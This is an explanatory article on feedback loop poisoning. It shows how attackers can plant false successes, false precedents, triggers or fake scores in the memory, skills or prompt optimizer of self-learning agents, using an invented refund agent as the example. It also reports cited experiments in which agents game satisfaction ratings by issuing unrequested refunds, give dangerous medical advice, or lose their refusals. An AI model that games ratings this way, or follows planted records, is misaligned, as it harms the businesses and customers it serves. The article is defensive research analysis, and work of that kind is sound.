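# Feedback loop poisoning: how planted successes change an agent that learns from its own record, and how to prevent it

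## How an agent learns from its own record, and what a planted success is

An AI agent is a program in which a large language model chooses and carries out actions, such as looking up an order, writing to a customer or paying a refund. Some agents improve with use because the system around the model keeps past interactions, marks the ones that ended well, and draws on those when a similar case comes up. In feedback loop poisoning, an attacker puts false or misleading successes into this history. The agent learns from them as it would from any others, and its behaviour shifts in the direction the attacker wants. The attacker needs no access to the agent's code and gives it no instructions. FINOS's *Adaptive-learning and continuous-learning exploitation*, an entry in a threat catalogue from an open-source foundation for the finance industry, describes an adversary who gradually skews an agent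 with misleading signals. It attributes the vulnerability to inadequate validation of what the agent learns from.

Customer service is a natural place to worry about planted successes, because strangers talk to the agent all day and then rate the result. Agents with some power over money are already on the market. PYMNTS's *AWS Launches AI Agents That Predict Returns and Process Refunds* (2026) reports one such launch, by Amazon's cloud business. A refund agent that applies a fixed policy and keeps no memory of past cases isn't vulnerable, because it doesn't learn from its record.

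### The learning loop

The loop has four steps: record, judge, store and reuse. The system records what the customer asked for, what the agent did and how the interaction ended. The verdict may come from the customer's star rating, a second model's opinion or a check of the facts (did the parcel come back?), and it becomes a success label on the record. The system stores the labelled record and later uses it to shape how the agent handles new cases. Those cases produce new records, so a mistake that earns a good label can help cause the next one.

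Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, write the whole cycle as a single update:

θ′ = f(θ, τ, r)

Here θ is everything in the agent that can change, which includes the model, its memory, its tools and its workflow. The trajectory τ is the sequence of situations and actions in one task, and r is the feedback on it, from either the environment or the agent's self-critique. The function f is whatever procedure turns these into a changed agent, θ′. A designer tries to choose f to maximize total utility over many tasks, but utility is itself a function of τ and r, and the true merit of a decision appears nowhere in the formula. In customer service, much of τ and r comes from outsiders, since the customer writes one side of the conversation and often gives the rating as well.

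### Four ways of reusing a success

The simplest form of reuse is retrieval. The system fetches the stored records most similar to a new case and shows them to the model as examples. AgentNet (Shao and colleagues), for instance, saves both successful and failed trajectories and gives the model the relevant ones when a new task arrives. Retrieval doesn't change the model itself, but models tend to copy the examples they are given. *OEP* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2026), a paper on poisoning agents with correct but misleading experience, cites earlier research which found that agents given a similar input repeat the old method with little regard for whether it fits. A planted record can therefore take effect as soon as the next request arrives, but only if that request is similar enough to retrieve it.

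Other systems distil many records into a skill, which is a standing written instruction. *SkillClaw* (Ma et al., 2026) describes one such system. Agents belonging to different users record their full sessions, including the user's prompt, the agent's actions and the results its tools returned, and upload them to a common pool. A central engine periodically processes the pool, updates the shared skills and sends them to every agent. One user's session can therefore change what everyone else's agent does, even though the users never interact.

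Promotion is the step that turns a pattern in the records into a rule for future cases. *When Experience Becomes Instruction* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats it as a security boundary because it turns material from untrusted contributors into trusted instructions. *Practice Makes Unsafe* (2026), a study of how self-improving agents pick up bad skills, classes SkillClaw as ungated because every session goes on to the summarising step, whatever its reward. According to Chen and colleagues, an operator can switch on a judge of session quality and a check before publication, but these assess only quality, not whether the source can be trusted. Trace2Skill, the other system they examined, sends successes and failures to separate analyst models and then merges the findings. Since such a system also learns from failures, an attacker can plant failures as well as successes.

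In a third arrangement, the system rewrites the agent's own instructions. *Self-improving agents*, by Arize, a company that sells monitoring tools for AI systems, gives SkillOpt as an example. The model stays frozen while the system edits an external document that the model reads. This arrangement overlaps with distilled skills, since SkillOpt's document is itself a skill document. The difference is that the system keeps revising a text the agent already uses, while SkillClaw can also add new skills to a library. The FINOS entry covers this kind of arrangement when it describes using execution outcomes to refine prompts, adjust configurations or improve the choice of tools.

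Retraining changes an agent most deeply because it alters the model's weights, the numerical parameters that determine its output. *Agent-in-the-Loop* (2025) describes a customer-support system in which people annotate live conversations, noting which response they preferred, why they adopted it, whether the retrieved knowledge was relevant and what was missing. The system adds these annotations to its training data, and the time between model updates fell from months to weeks. A pilot in the United States improved the accuracy of retrieval and the helpfulness of responses. Faster updates also leave less time to notice a bad batch of annotations. As Arize observes, changes to weights are less transparent than changes to text and usually more expensive to test and reverse.

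### An invented refund agent

A single example will serve for everything that follows. The shop, its agent and all the numbers are invented.

The agent receives 1,000 refund requests a week. Of these, 100 fall outside the shop's policy, and the agent wrongly grants 5 of those. The average refund is $80, so its mistakes cost $400 a week. Granting all 100 would cost $8,000 a week. Each additional wrongful refund per week adds about $4,160 over a year.

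The shop stores a record of every case that the customer rates five stars. For each new request, the system retrieves the five most similar records and shows them to the model. The system also distils each batch of 30 records into rules and adds them to the agent's standing instructions. Once a month, the shop retrains the model on the stored records.

If the system retrieves a planted record, that record makes up a fifth of the examples the model sees for that request. It makes up a thirtieth of a batch, and a much smaller share of a month's five-star cases. But these shares are a poor guide to harm, because a retrieved example affects only similar requests, while a rule distilled from a batch may apply to every customer until somebody removes it.

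### Three kinds of planted success

A planted success is a record that an attacker inserts or causes to be created so that the agent learns a behaviour as if it had worked. Such records can have very different flaws, which can require very different checks to detect.

A planted success may be a forgery, a case that never happened. Suppose the agent's record at the invented shop contains a made-up case in which a customer asked for a refund on a coat long after the return period had ended, the agent paid, and she gave five stars. Whoever planted it could write to the record or to a feed that fills it. Anyone who compared the case with the shop's order and payment data would see at once that it was forged.

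A real interaction with a false success label is harder to spot. This time a real customer asks for a refund on a real coat. He has no right to the refund, but the agent makes one of its five weekly mistakes and grants it, and he rates the agent five stars. Every detail matches the order data except the success label, which is wrong because the stars measure whether the customer was pleased, and customers are generally pleased to get a refund even when they have no right to it. The shop's storage rule adds to the problem, because a customer whom the agent correctly refuses seldom gives five stars. Most of the 95 correct refusals therefore never reach the store, and the agent's history of out-of-policy requests consists largely of its errors. An attacker who provokes such errors on purpose adds more of them to a record already skewed toward granting these refunds.

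The last possibility is a true success that does not hold for other cases. The maker of a kettle recalls a faulty batch and asks customers to throw the kettles away. The agent refunds one without demanding its return, which is right, and earns a rating it deserves. A rule to refund kettles without a return would nevertheless be wrong for every kettle outside the recall. Wang and colleagues define this kind of experience by two conditions. The solution must be correct for the task it came from, and the method behind it must have an expected success rate below some small threshold ε on ordinary tasks:

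E[S(t, m)] < ε

where S(t, m) is 1 if method m solves task t and 0 if it does not. They contrast such records with earlier attacks, among them MemoryGraft, that put openly unsafe procedures into an agent's memory, where a content filter has something to find.

Their measurements suggest that correct records can sharply reduce an agent's accuracy. A self-improving agent built on GPT-4o solved 91.4% of mathematics problems after ordinary experience and 40.3% after the attack. With the newer GPT-5.4, in a different agent framework, accuracy fell from 98.9% to 28.6%, although the same agent's accuracy at using tools fell only from 100% to 96.5%. These drops can't be attributed entirely to non-transferable successes, because the attack also attached to each case a hypothetical account of the grave consequences of doing anything else. Wang and colleagues argue that isolated local successes would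 rarely lead an agent to the exact rule an attacker wanted.

### Prompt injection, and drift without an attacker

Prompt injection is the better-known attack on agents. An attacker hides an instruction in material the agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the model follows it as though it came from the operator. At the invented shop, a customer's message might hide an instruction to approve the claim. If the attack works, it affects that claim, and the effect usually ends with the session. A planted success reads as an ordinary case history and contains no instruction. It causes harm later, when the agent handles requests from customers who may have no connection with the attacker.

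Chen and colleagues also distinguish their attack on skill-distilling systems from the poisoning of documents that a model retrieves. A bad document corrupts the answer it is retrieved for, whereas a bad trajectory must get through several steps before it has an effect. It must pass the filter, the distilling model must attribute the good result to the attacker's behaviour and classify that behaviour as generally useful, and the behaviour must then be included in the written skill. Several consistent records are much more likely to achieve this than one, because a distilling model can treat a single odd record as an accident. Once the behaviour is in the skill, it can affect every task that uses the skill.

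The distinction is less sharp for an agent that learns from retrieved examples, because the planted record enters the model's context directly. The record also persists, and the system may retrieve it again for each similar case. An attacker can also combine the two methods. Wang and colleagues mention research attacks, such as Zombie Agents, that make an agent rewrite its own memory, so that a message it reads once gives the attacker lasting control.

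An agent's behaviour can drift without an attacker. Shao and colleagues had SE-Agent, a coding agent, work on a standard set of software problems for three rounds and distil strategies from its own attempts, with nothing planted. In a separate safety test, the agent refused 99.4% of the harmful requests beforehand and 54.4% when given the distilled strategies. This result covers one agent on one model, but it shows that a lasting change in behaviour does not prove poisoning. The paper's example of a service agent that starts offering refunds unasked is closer to the shop's situation. Drift and poisoning work through the same feedback loop and may look identical from outside, but they call for different responses because an attacker chooses how the behaviour changes and can try again after the shop fixes a weakness.

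There appears to be no publicly documented case of anyone deliberately poisoning a deployed refund agent in this way. The closest account is in *How to tackle agentic drift and build trust at scale* (2026) by Amla, an executive at the consulting arm of the IT services company Kyndryl. A customer persuaded a service agent to grant a refund and then left a glowing public review, after which the agent began to grant refunds more freely, against company policy. Amla names neither the company nor a source, and his firm sells help with such problems, so the story remains unconfirmed. It also doesn't describe an attack, since Amla writes that the agent "had not been hacked" and nothing in the account suggests that the customer wanted more than his own money back.

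The lack of known cases is weak evidence of how often the attack occurs. A shop whose agent had become lenient would see more refunds and happier customers, with no obvious reason to suspect the stored records. If it did suspect them, it might well keep quiet. The direct evidence comes from experiments. Chen and colleagues got both SkillClaw and Trace2Skill to write an attacker's behaviour into skills, but they used harmless stand-ins for that behaviour and examined the text of the skills without running them.

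## Finding out who can write to the agent's record

Anyone protecting a learning agent needs to know who can add to its record. Database permissions show only part of this, because the system around the agent writes most records itself, using whatever the agent has just read. The practical way to find out is to list every kind of outside content the agent receives and trace each one through the learning loop, checking whether it ends up in a record, who controls it, how many records one party can add, and whether the agent will use those records in other customers' cases.

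### A map for the refund agent

The table below applies these questions to the invented shop. All its customers share one store of records, and the shop doesn't limit how many cases an account can open.

| Channel | Who controls the content | How much one party can add | Whose later cases draw on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | The customer | One record for each case rated five stars | Anyone with a similar request |
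| Ratings | The same customer | One rating per case, which decides whether the shop stores it | Anyone with a similar request, and every customer after the monthly retraining |
| Uploaded receipts | The customer, or whoever made the file | Several files per case | Anyone with a similar request, if the record keeps the receipt's text |
| Help-desk tickets | Anyone who can email the shop | One record for each ticket that becomes a five-star case | Anyone with a similar request |
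| Web pages the agent looks up | The page's owner | One page can enter every case in which the agent reads it | Anyone asking about the same product |
| Human agents' notes | Staff, and customers whose claims staff copy down | One note for each case that staff take over | Anyone with a similar request |

Text from any of these channels can reach every customer once the system turns it into a rule. Chat and ratings need the closest review because the same customer controls both.

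To judge the number of records one party can add, the operator needs to compare it with the number of similar records. At the invented shop, at most 5 wrongful refunds a week enter the agent's record. If an attacker obtains another 5, they make up only 0.5% of the week's 1,000 requests, but at least half of that week's stored cases in which the agent granted a refund against policy. Since the system retrieves cases by similarity, the agent may well see those cases as examples when the next customer makes an out-of-policy request.

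The check should cover tools and other agents as well as what customers type. *MemPoison* (Gao, Xia and colleagues, 2026) tested ten agents and found that content which reached memory through tools or other agents corrupted later behaviour more often than content from users. This suggests that receipts and web pages are a bigger risk at the shop than customers' messages. How often someone can write to the record matters too. *When Agents Remember Too Much* (Torres, Shrestha and Misra, 2026) observes that the Zombie Agents attack needed the agent to store the same text hundreds of times, which simple removal of duplicates would prevent. A limit on cases per account also helps, though less if one person can open many accounts.

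The operator can check the finished table by sending a harmless, uniquely worded message through each channel and then searching the records, rules and training files for that message. Channels that nobody thought of as inputs tend to be missing from the design documents.

### Why agents store what outsiders give them

An outsider's text enters an agent's memory only if something in the system triggers a write. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes four write channels by what triggers the write and what determines its content. In the first, outside text explicitly tells the agent to remember something, and the agent does. In the second, the operator's standing instructions tell the agent to save anything useful, and the model chooses what to save. In the third, the system saves a summary of a conversation that has ended or grown too long. In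 the fourth, the agent turns a completed task into a skill. The invented shop's rule-writing step resembles the fourth channel, but the shop's store of cases doesn't fit neatly into any of them, because a customer's five-star rating triggers the write.

Dash and colleagues trace the danger to nine structural weaknesses. Two are in the model, which can't reliably tell instructions from data or keep track of where a passage came from. Two are in the prompts, which give vague guidance on what to save and summarising instructions that treat trusted and untrusted text alike. The other five are in the surrounding system. It stores memories without checking them, mixes all sources in one context, lets the length of outside text trigger summarising, and saves new skills without inspection. Where an agent also refines its skills, itGcounts each run without an error as confirmation, so a harmful step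 becomes more established with use.

The missing checks and the self-confirming refinement matter most for a refund agent, because a planted success can exploit them without containing any instruction.

Dash and colleagues derive six classes of attack from these weaknesses. An attacker can insert a direct command to remember something, or a command that takes effect when the user gives some common reply. An attacker can also repeat a claim so that it counts as important in a summary, or supply a false fact that fits the agent's policy on what to save. The last two classes are the closest to feedback loop poisoning. In one, the attacker plants a false precedent, which is an invented account of a past success. In the other, the attacker creates an interaction from which the agent writes a harmful skill.

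MPBench measures these attacks with 3,240 test cases. It was run on two general-purpose agents, OpenClaw and HERMES, with the same underlying model. Each test first checked whether the attacker's instruction had reached the agent's memory. If it had, the test opened a new session and checked whether the instruction influenced the agent there. On average, the write succeeded in 66.67% of cases on HERMES and 34.25% on OpenClaw. After a successful write, the instruction influenced the agent in the later session in 64.70% of cases on HERMES and 17.40% on OpenClaw.

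The second rate covers only successful writes, so multiplying the two rates gives the share of all attempts that succeeded at both stages. For false precedents, that share is about 26% on HERMES and 4% on OpenClaw. For harmful skills, it is about 36% on HERMES; OpenClaw doesn't create skills in this way.

Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how readily each agent writes to and retrieves from its memory. HERMES saves more freely and loads its memory into every new session, whereas OpenClaw reads its memory only when it calls a search tool. They conclude that agents designed to write and retrieve more freely are "proportionally easier to poison". Two agents that also differ in other ways are not enough to establish a proportion, but it makes sense that freer writing and retrieval would make poisoning easier. A system that stores every five-star case and always retrieves five examples is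 permissive in both respects.

The percentages don't carry over to the shop, because Dash and colleagues exclude attackers who are themselves users of the agent and memory that several users share, and a refund agent usually has both. Their test of filters against prompt injection is more useful here. PromptArmor, the best filter as supplied, caught 84.44% of the attacks that carried recognisable signs, such as explicit commands, but only 42.50% of those that read like ordinary content, a group that includes false precedents. An operator therefore shouldn't mark a channel in the table as safe just because a prompt-injection filter screens it.

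### Whether an ordinary customer could do it

The best-known evidence that users can poison a shared memory is in *Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025). In the paper's attack, MINJA, the attacker can only send queries and read the replies. The queries lead the agent to produce false reasoning, which the system stores as an ordinary record. When another user asks about the same patient or product, the agent retrieves the record and repeats the reasoning. Across three agents and four datasets, 98.2% of the attacker's queries produced the intended false reasoning, as did an average of 76.8% of later test queries about the target.

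One of the three, a web-shopping agent, is much like the invented refund agent. All users shared its memory, which kept only interactions that ended well. Dong and colleagues leave that judgement to the user. The attacker tried to steer shoppers looking for one item towards another. Keeping only successes offered little protection, as the attack succeeded in 77.4% of test queries when the agent ran on GPT-4 and in 98.9% when it ran on GPT-4o.

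Dong and colleagues started with a memory that was empty or held four ordinary records, and the ordinary queries they mixed in had nothing to do with the target. In *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents*, Devarangadi Sunil, Sinha and colleagues (2026) call these conditions idealized and question how well such results hold outside the laboratory. They repeated the attack on a medical-records agent, first with an empty memory and then with six ordinary records, two of which concerned the targeted patient. Attack success fell from 62% to 6.67% with GPT-4o-mini and from 52.94% to zero with a small Llama model.

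With GPT-4o-mini, the correct records about the patient resembled the later question more closely, so the agent retrieved them instead of the false ones. With Llama, the agent still retrieved false records, but the model followed the correct examples. Retrieving more records weakened this protection. When the agent retrieved five, as the invented shop does, the attack succeeded in 20% of cases with GPT-4o-mini and 13.33% with Llama. With ten, the rates rose to 38% and 27.27%.

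This small test used one pair of patients and two modest models, and it measured similarity by counting changed characters, which is cruder than comparing meanings. It started with two attack queries, whereas Dong and colleagues had used fifteen on their medical agent, although doubling the number to four made little difference. Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues argue that a hospital with millions of records would be very hard to attack, but that is a long extrapolation from a test with six records.

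Dong and colleagues had also varied the number of ordinary records, from 25 to 100. With more records, attack success dropped from 68.9% to 31.1% on one medical dataset, but only from 95.6% to 88.9% on another and from 98.9% to 97.8% on the shopping agent. They suggest that ordinary records crowded out the false ones in the first dataset because its questions were short and similar.

The two papers' findings can be reconciled, because ordinary records seem to protect an agent much more when they closely resemble the targeted case and show the right decision than when they merely add to the total. If so, the records that would protect the invented shop are correct refusals of out-of-policy requests, most of which it never stores. Even a very large collection of records could then contain almost nothing to counter a planted success.

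### Memory that selects what to keep

MINJA assumes that the system stores an interaction more or less as it happened. Many products instead have a model pick out the important facts and rewrite them. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) tested three such systems, A-Mem, LangMem and Mem0, in *MemPoison* (a different paper from the one by Gao and colleagues). Each system already had 2,000 ordinary entries in memory. MINJA succeeded in only 1% to 26% of test queries, depending on the system and the type of agent. Their own attack, designed for selective memory, succeeded in 77% to 95%.

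Selection therefore stops attacks made for simpler systems, but it doesn't stop someone who has studied it. The high figures do depend on a trigger, a particular phrase that must appear in the later request before the planted memory takes effect. A trigger would suit a fraudster who returns to the shop and includes the phrase in his own claims. It is less suited to making the agent lenient with everybody, since ordinary customers would have no reason to use the phrase.

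In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) compared five memory systems over longer periods. They put a single malicious instruction into the result of one tool call and then let the agent work through a series of ordinary tasks. The agent carried out the attacker's aim in at least one later task in 14.5% to 45.7% of runs, depending on the memory system. When they tuned the text to each system, the range rose to 30.1% to 71.0%.

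Systems did not reliably use what they had stored. Graphiti, which organises memory as a network of facts, stored some form of the untuned text in 98% of runs but returned it in only a third of later tasks. Mem0 stored it in only 61% of runs, perhaps because its fact-extraction step dropped or generalised the text. An operator who finds planted content in the store still has to check which cases retrieved it.

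A long ordinary history weakened the attack here as well. After about 50 earlier conversations, the attacker's aim appeared in no more than 5.3% of later tasks on any system, and never on Letta. Yet 45% of runs on Memora still contained at least one affected task. Someone who sampled a few decisions from such an agent would probably see nothing wrong. These experiments used planted instructions, so they show how memory carries outside text into later tasks but do not measure how often planted successes would affect those tasks.

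### Text already in a trusted file

Some agents keep their lessons in plain text files, as the invented shop does with its rules. In *Bad Memory*, Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues (2026) studied two such agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. They first tried to make the agents overwrite their own memory files by showing them untrusted outside content, and found this difficult. They give no success rate for these preliminary attempts, so the finding is only weak evidence that outside content can't change the files this way.

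They then placed malicious text directly in the files and ran ten trials for each combination of model and goal. A rule to recommend a certain credit card worked every time with GPT-5.5 and never with Claude Opus 4.7. A rule to install an outdated software package with known security flaws worked in nine of ten trials with Opus 4.7. Code to expose a user's private key failed every time with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 but worked in eight of ten trials with the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5.

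When Gadgil and colleagues ran several sessions in a row, Opus 4.7 refused to follow the credit-card rule but left it in the file in nine of ten sequences. It recommended deleting the rule but asked the user first. A later session on a weaker model could still have followed the rule.

But planted text doesn't always have a clear effect. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (Santos de Moura and Güler, 2026) tested newer models with memory files that favoured removing security checks from code. Over 36 tasks, the share of secure code changed by between -8 and +6 percentage points, with no consistent pattern across agents or wording. The effect evidently depends on the model and on what the text asks for. A rule to be generous with refunds looks more like the credit-card rule than the theft of a key, since a real business might have written it and a model has little reason to refuse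 it. The shop would have to test whether its own agent follows such a rule.

This makes write access to the rules more valuable to an attacker than access to single records, so the map should include anyone who can edit the rules directly, such as staff, contractors and suppliers of ready-made skills.

### Use by real attackers

Practitioners say attackers have yet to adopt memory poisoning widely. In IT Pro's *What is memory poisoning and who is at risk?*, David Kasabji, head of threat intelligence at the IT company Conscia, says that for now mainly researchers demonstrate it. The article is undated, but it refers to a warning by the security company Forcepoint that TechRadar's *Experts find AI agents can be tricked into 'remembering' fake facts* covered in August 2026. Ray Canzanese of Netskope Threat Labs adds that customer service agents are "especially vulnerable" because they process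 so much outside data. Security firms have an interest in such warnings, so Kasabji's more modest assessment is more persuasive.

Attackers have made limited use of memory poisoning. Gadgil and colleagues cite a report by the security company Snyk on a real campaign in which attackers distributed malicious skills through ClawHub, a public registry. The skills altered agents' memory files so that the compromise would last. Gadgil and colleagues also describe a demonstration by Cisco in which a malicious software package changed Claude Code's memory across all of a user's projects. Anthropic then closed that route. According to TechRadar, researchers have also shown that memory poisoning works against ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Microsoft 365 Copilot.

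These cases show that attackers value an agent's memory and have found ways into it, but not that anyone has taught an agent through false successes. In the Snyk and Cisco cases, the victim had to install something, whereas someone attacking a refund agent would only need to be a customer. That is easier to attempt, but the attacker would also need the agent to make the wrong decision and the shop not to reverse it.

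### What published rules ask

Guidance for operators now covers the problem. The FINOS entry on adaptive learning implies that a firm should check feedback before its agent learns from it. OWASP, a foundation known for its lists of software security risks, included memory and context poisoning in its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025, under the code ASI06. Neither document is law, and Gadgil and colleagues note that the OWASP list has no method for testing whether an attack persists from one session to the next. A firm using the list would still need to test for this by planting something in one session and looking for its effect in later ones.

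The European Union's AI Act goes further, but only for systems that it classes as high-risk. Under Article 15, developers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, and must address any such feedback loops with suitable measures. The article also requires high-risk systems to withstand attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their behaviour, with measures against data poisoning where appropriate.

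The requirement on feedback loops describes the invented shop's problem well, since wrongful refunds earn five stars and are reused as examples. The wording on data poisoning fits less well because it refers to manipulation of the training data set, and the Act defines training data as data used to fit a system's learnable parameters. That definition covers the shop's monthly retraining but not clearly its retrieved examples or written rules. A customer who uses the chat as intended also may not count as an unauthorised third party.

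An ordinary refund agent would probably not be high-risk under the Act, which reserves that class for safety components of certain regulated products and for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, law enforcement and access to essential services. Deciding shop refunds is not a listed use. The same agent could become high-risk if it also assessed customers' creditworthiness, for example to let them pay in instalments, or decided whether a public authority should grant or reclaim essential benefits, because both are listed uses.

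## Deciding what counts as a success

The hypothetical shop's first priority should be changing its five-star rule, unless outsiders can write directly to the agent's record. The rule determines which decisions the agent sees again. Planted successes need a good label to enter the record, and a rule that already favours wrongful refunds lets ordinary customers shift the agent's behaviour even without an attacker. Outsiders with write access could add the label themselves, so the shop would have to remove that access first.

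### Satisfaction as the label

Shao and colleagues tested what happens when user satisfaction defines success and there is no attacker. They used AgentNet's method of storing and retrieving past cases. For their static experiment, they wrote the histories by hand and counted a past interaction as a success if the user's satisfaction score was at least 90 out of 100. In each of 40 test cases, drawn from sales, customer service, medicine and finance, a model saw three successes and three failures with the feedback each had earned, the success rate of each available action, and a new request. Gemini 2.5 Pro and a human judge then assessed whether the history had led to an inappropriate decision.

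None of the seven models made an unsafe decision without a history. When they could see a history of which actions had earned high satisfaction scores, leading models such as GPT-5, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro made unsafe decisions in more than 60% of cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worst and GPT-5 did best. The instructions defined success as a high satisfaction score in both cases, so that definition alone did no visible harm.

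In one customer-service case, refunds had a success rate of 99.5% in the history, and explanations of policy had a rate of 2%. A customer asked what the exchange policy was, and Gemini 2.5 Pro refunded the customer's latest order. To justify this, it cited both rates and an earlier case in which someone asked about returns, received a refund without requesting one and gave a score of 99. In a medical case, the same model advised a person with a gunshot wound to the chest to rest and breathe steadily. Recommending emergency care had a success rate of 1% in that history because earlier patients had resented unnecessary hospital visits. Shao and colleagues point out that patients who come to serious harm often can't leave a rating. The shop's record has a milder form of the same gap because it is missing refusals.

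Unsafe decisions were less common in medicine and finance than in service and sales. Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, advised hospital care for a gunshot victim even though that advice had poor ratings. Shao and colleagues suggest that obvious danger triggers a model's safety training. If so, a model is likely to follow the record in low-stakes decisions such as refunds. But the researchers made these histories extremely one-sided, so the percentages don't predict how often a real shop's agent would make unsafe decisions.

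In the dynamic experiment, the agent started with no history. One model played customers who reported a problem or asked about a policy. A service agent used its memory to choose an action, and another model, acting as the customer, scored the reply. The score and comments went into the agent's memory before the next request. Shao and colleagues ran this for 100 rounds with Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct and tested the agent on ten requests after every ten rounds.

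The agent's behaviour was stable until round 60, then deteriorated abruptly. According to the logs, it had granted an unreasonable refund request between rounds 50 and 60 and received a high rating. After that it treated refunds as a way to get high ratings. The change may have been so fast because the agent's prompt listed the success rate of each action. If refunds had been rare until then, a single well-rated one could have given them an almost perfect rate.

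This was a single simulation with one model, and testing ten requests at a time can't distinguish a sudden change from a quick build-up between tests. The scoring rule is also unclear, because the scoring instructions printed in the paper are for a sales test in which a buyer rewards the seller for lying about a drone. Still, the run suggests that one wrong decision labeled as good may be enough to change the agent, even when nobody planted it.

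Shao and colleagues also tried telling the models to treat memories as references and decide independently. In the static cases, this reduced the average unsafe rate from 71.8% to 51.4%. Such a warning is easy to add and worth including, but it leaves the misleading labels in place.

### Biased feedback over several rounds

*MemEvoBench* (Xie, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures the effect of biased feedback separately from that of misleading memories. The benchmark covers seven fields, including customer service, and each test starts with a memory that mixes correct and misleading entries. The agent answers three related requests, and each answer is added to its memory before the next request. In half of the runs, a model also plays a biased user who criticises safe answers that have a downside for the user and praises risky shortcuts.

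The comparison is clearest in the question-and-answer tasks. In the first round, before any feedback had entered memory, the nine models gave misleading or unsafe answers in 76.2% of cases on average, with or without the biased user. By the third round, the average was 75.2% without biased feedback and 85.5% with it. GPT-5's rate rose from 49% to 59% without biased feedback and from 49% to 78% with it. Gemini 2.5 Pro's rate fell from 67% to 55% without it but rose from 66% to 80% with it.

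Instructions to examine memories critically helped, but biased feedback reduced the benefit. With these instructions, the third-round average was 54.5% without the biased user and 69.6% with that user.

The benchmark's other tasks, in which agents use tools to do work, are harder to interpret. Even without memory, Qwen3-32B acted unsafely in 78.3% of first-round cases and 89.2% of third-round cases, and its rates with the misleading memory were nearly the same. The later requests may have been harder. The simulated user was also biased in every interaction, unlike real customers. At the shop, however, the bias is built into the decision, since almost any refund pleases the customer.

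### How quickly the refund agent could drift

Suppose customers at the invented shop give five stars to 90% of wrongful refunds and 10% of correct refusals. In the first round, the agent refuses 95 out-of-policy requests and grants 5. The shop stores only the five-star cases, which on average are 9.5 refusals and 4.5 grants. Grants make up 5% of the decisions but 32% of the stored examples.

If g is the share of requests that the agent grants, and s is the share of grants among the stored examples, then

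s / (1 − s) = (0.9 / 0.1) × g / (1 − g)

The label therefore multiplies the odds of a grant by nine. If the agent copies the share of grants it sees, it wrongly grants 32% of requests in the next round, then 81%, then 97%. If each round lasts a week and each refund is $80, the weekly cost rises from $400 to about $2,600, then $6,500, then $7,800.

If an attacker adds ten planted successes in the first round, the store then holds 14.5 grants and 9.5 refusals, so the share of grants is 60% instead of 32%. That is a large jump, but in terms of odds it puts the store only about half a round ahead of where the customers' ratings would have taken it anyway.

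These figures assume that the agent copies proportions exactly and that the shop replaces its stored examples each round. They also assume that retrieval gives a fair sample of the out-of-policy cases, and that customers' requests and rating habits stay the same. The table shows what happens when the first two assumptions change. When the agent imitates less closely, its grant rate is a weighted average of its original 5% and the share of grants in the examples it sees.

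| Assumption | Start | After 1 round | After 2 | After 3 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full imitation, store replaced each round | 5% | 32% | 81% | 97% | Near 100% |
| The same, with ten planted successes in round one | 5% | 60% | 93% | 99% | Near 100% |
| Full imitation, old records kept | 5% | 32% | 67% | 83% | Near 100% |
| Examples have half the weight | 5% | 19% | 36% | 44% | 47% |
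| Examples have a fifth of the weight | 5% | 10% | 14% | 16% | 17% |

An agent that imitates its examples less strongly, giving them a fifth of the weight, ends up granting 17% of out-of-policy requests. That is more than three times the original rate but far from a collapse. Ten planted successes in round one wouldn't change any of these long-run figures, only how soon the agent reaches them, unless the attacker kept adding more.

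Real agents may imitate more or less strongly than any row assumes. In the static experiment, the models followed their histories even when a customer had asked only for information, but in the medical-records test by Devarangadi Sunil and colleagues, a model followed correct examples despite also retrieving false ones. The shop can measure how strongly its own agent imitates by repeating the same requests while varying the number of grants among the five retrieved examples.

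The shop should also measure the share of wrongful grants that get stored, divided by the share of correct refusals that get stored. With five-star ratings as the label, this ratio is nine. A ratio above one pushes the agent towards wrongful grants, and a ratio below one pushes it away from them. Staff can estimate the ratio by reviewing a sample of out-of-policy cases, although at 5 wrongful grants a week, it would take ten weeks to collect 50.

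### Poisoned scores in prompt optimization

The same problem arises when a system rewrites an agent's instructions to raise a score. Zhao, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Are My Optimized Prompts Compromised?*, studied attacks on this process. They began with a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant. In each of 50 steps, GPT-4.1 answered ten requests, a separate model scored the answers, and GPT-4.1 rewrote the instruction based on the scores. In most runs, all the requests were harmful ones that the model should refuse.

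The attack success rate (ASR) is the share of 300 other harmful requests to which the model gave a harmful answer. Zhao and colleagues compared its highest value over all T steps with its value at the start:

ΔASR = max(ASR₁, …, ASR_T) − ASR₀

They took the highest value because an operator might stop optimizing at any step. Their main results follow, with small discrepancies due to rounding.

| Set-up | ASR at start | Highest ASR | Change in points |
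|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness score, harmful requests | 7% | 5% | −2 |
| Correctness score, harmful requests | 8% | 27% | +18 |
| Harmfulness score passed off as helpfulness | 7% | 54% | +48 |
| The same, with GPT-5.1 | 1% | 24% | +24 |
| Fake scores inside the requests | 7% | 30% | +23 |
| Fake scores and a correctness score | 8% | 56% | +48 |
| Fake scores, with 90% of requests from a mostly harmless set | 8% | 18% | +10 |
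| Fake scores, with request boundaries marked | 7% | 15% | +7 |

Harmful requests alone didn't weaken the model when Zhao and colleagues scored its answers for helpfulness. After the first batch, the optimizer added an instruction to refuse such requests, although its only stated aim was helpfulness. When they scored the answers for correctness instead, the attack success rate rose by 18 points, even though nobody had tampered with the scores. They attribute the difference to the helpfulness score, which seems to have also rewarded harmlessness. An operator can therefore create a weakness by choosing a score that leaves out something important, as the shop did with its star rating.

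Replacing the score with one that rewarded harm had a much larger effect, and a second optimizer, Trace, gave a similar result. This attack requires control of the scoring service, but the fake-score attack only requires sending requests that contain text that looks like a score, which the optimizer treats as real feedback.

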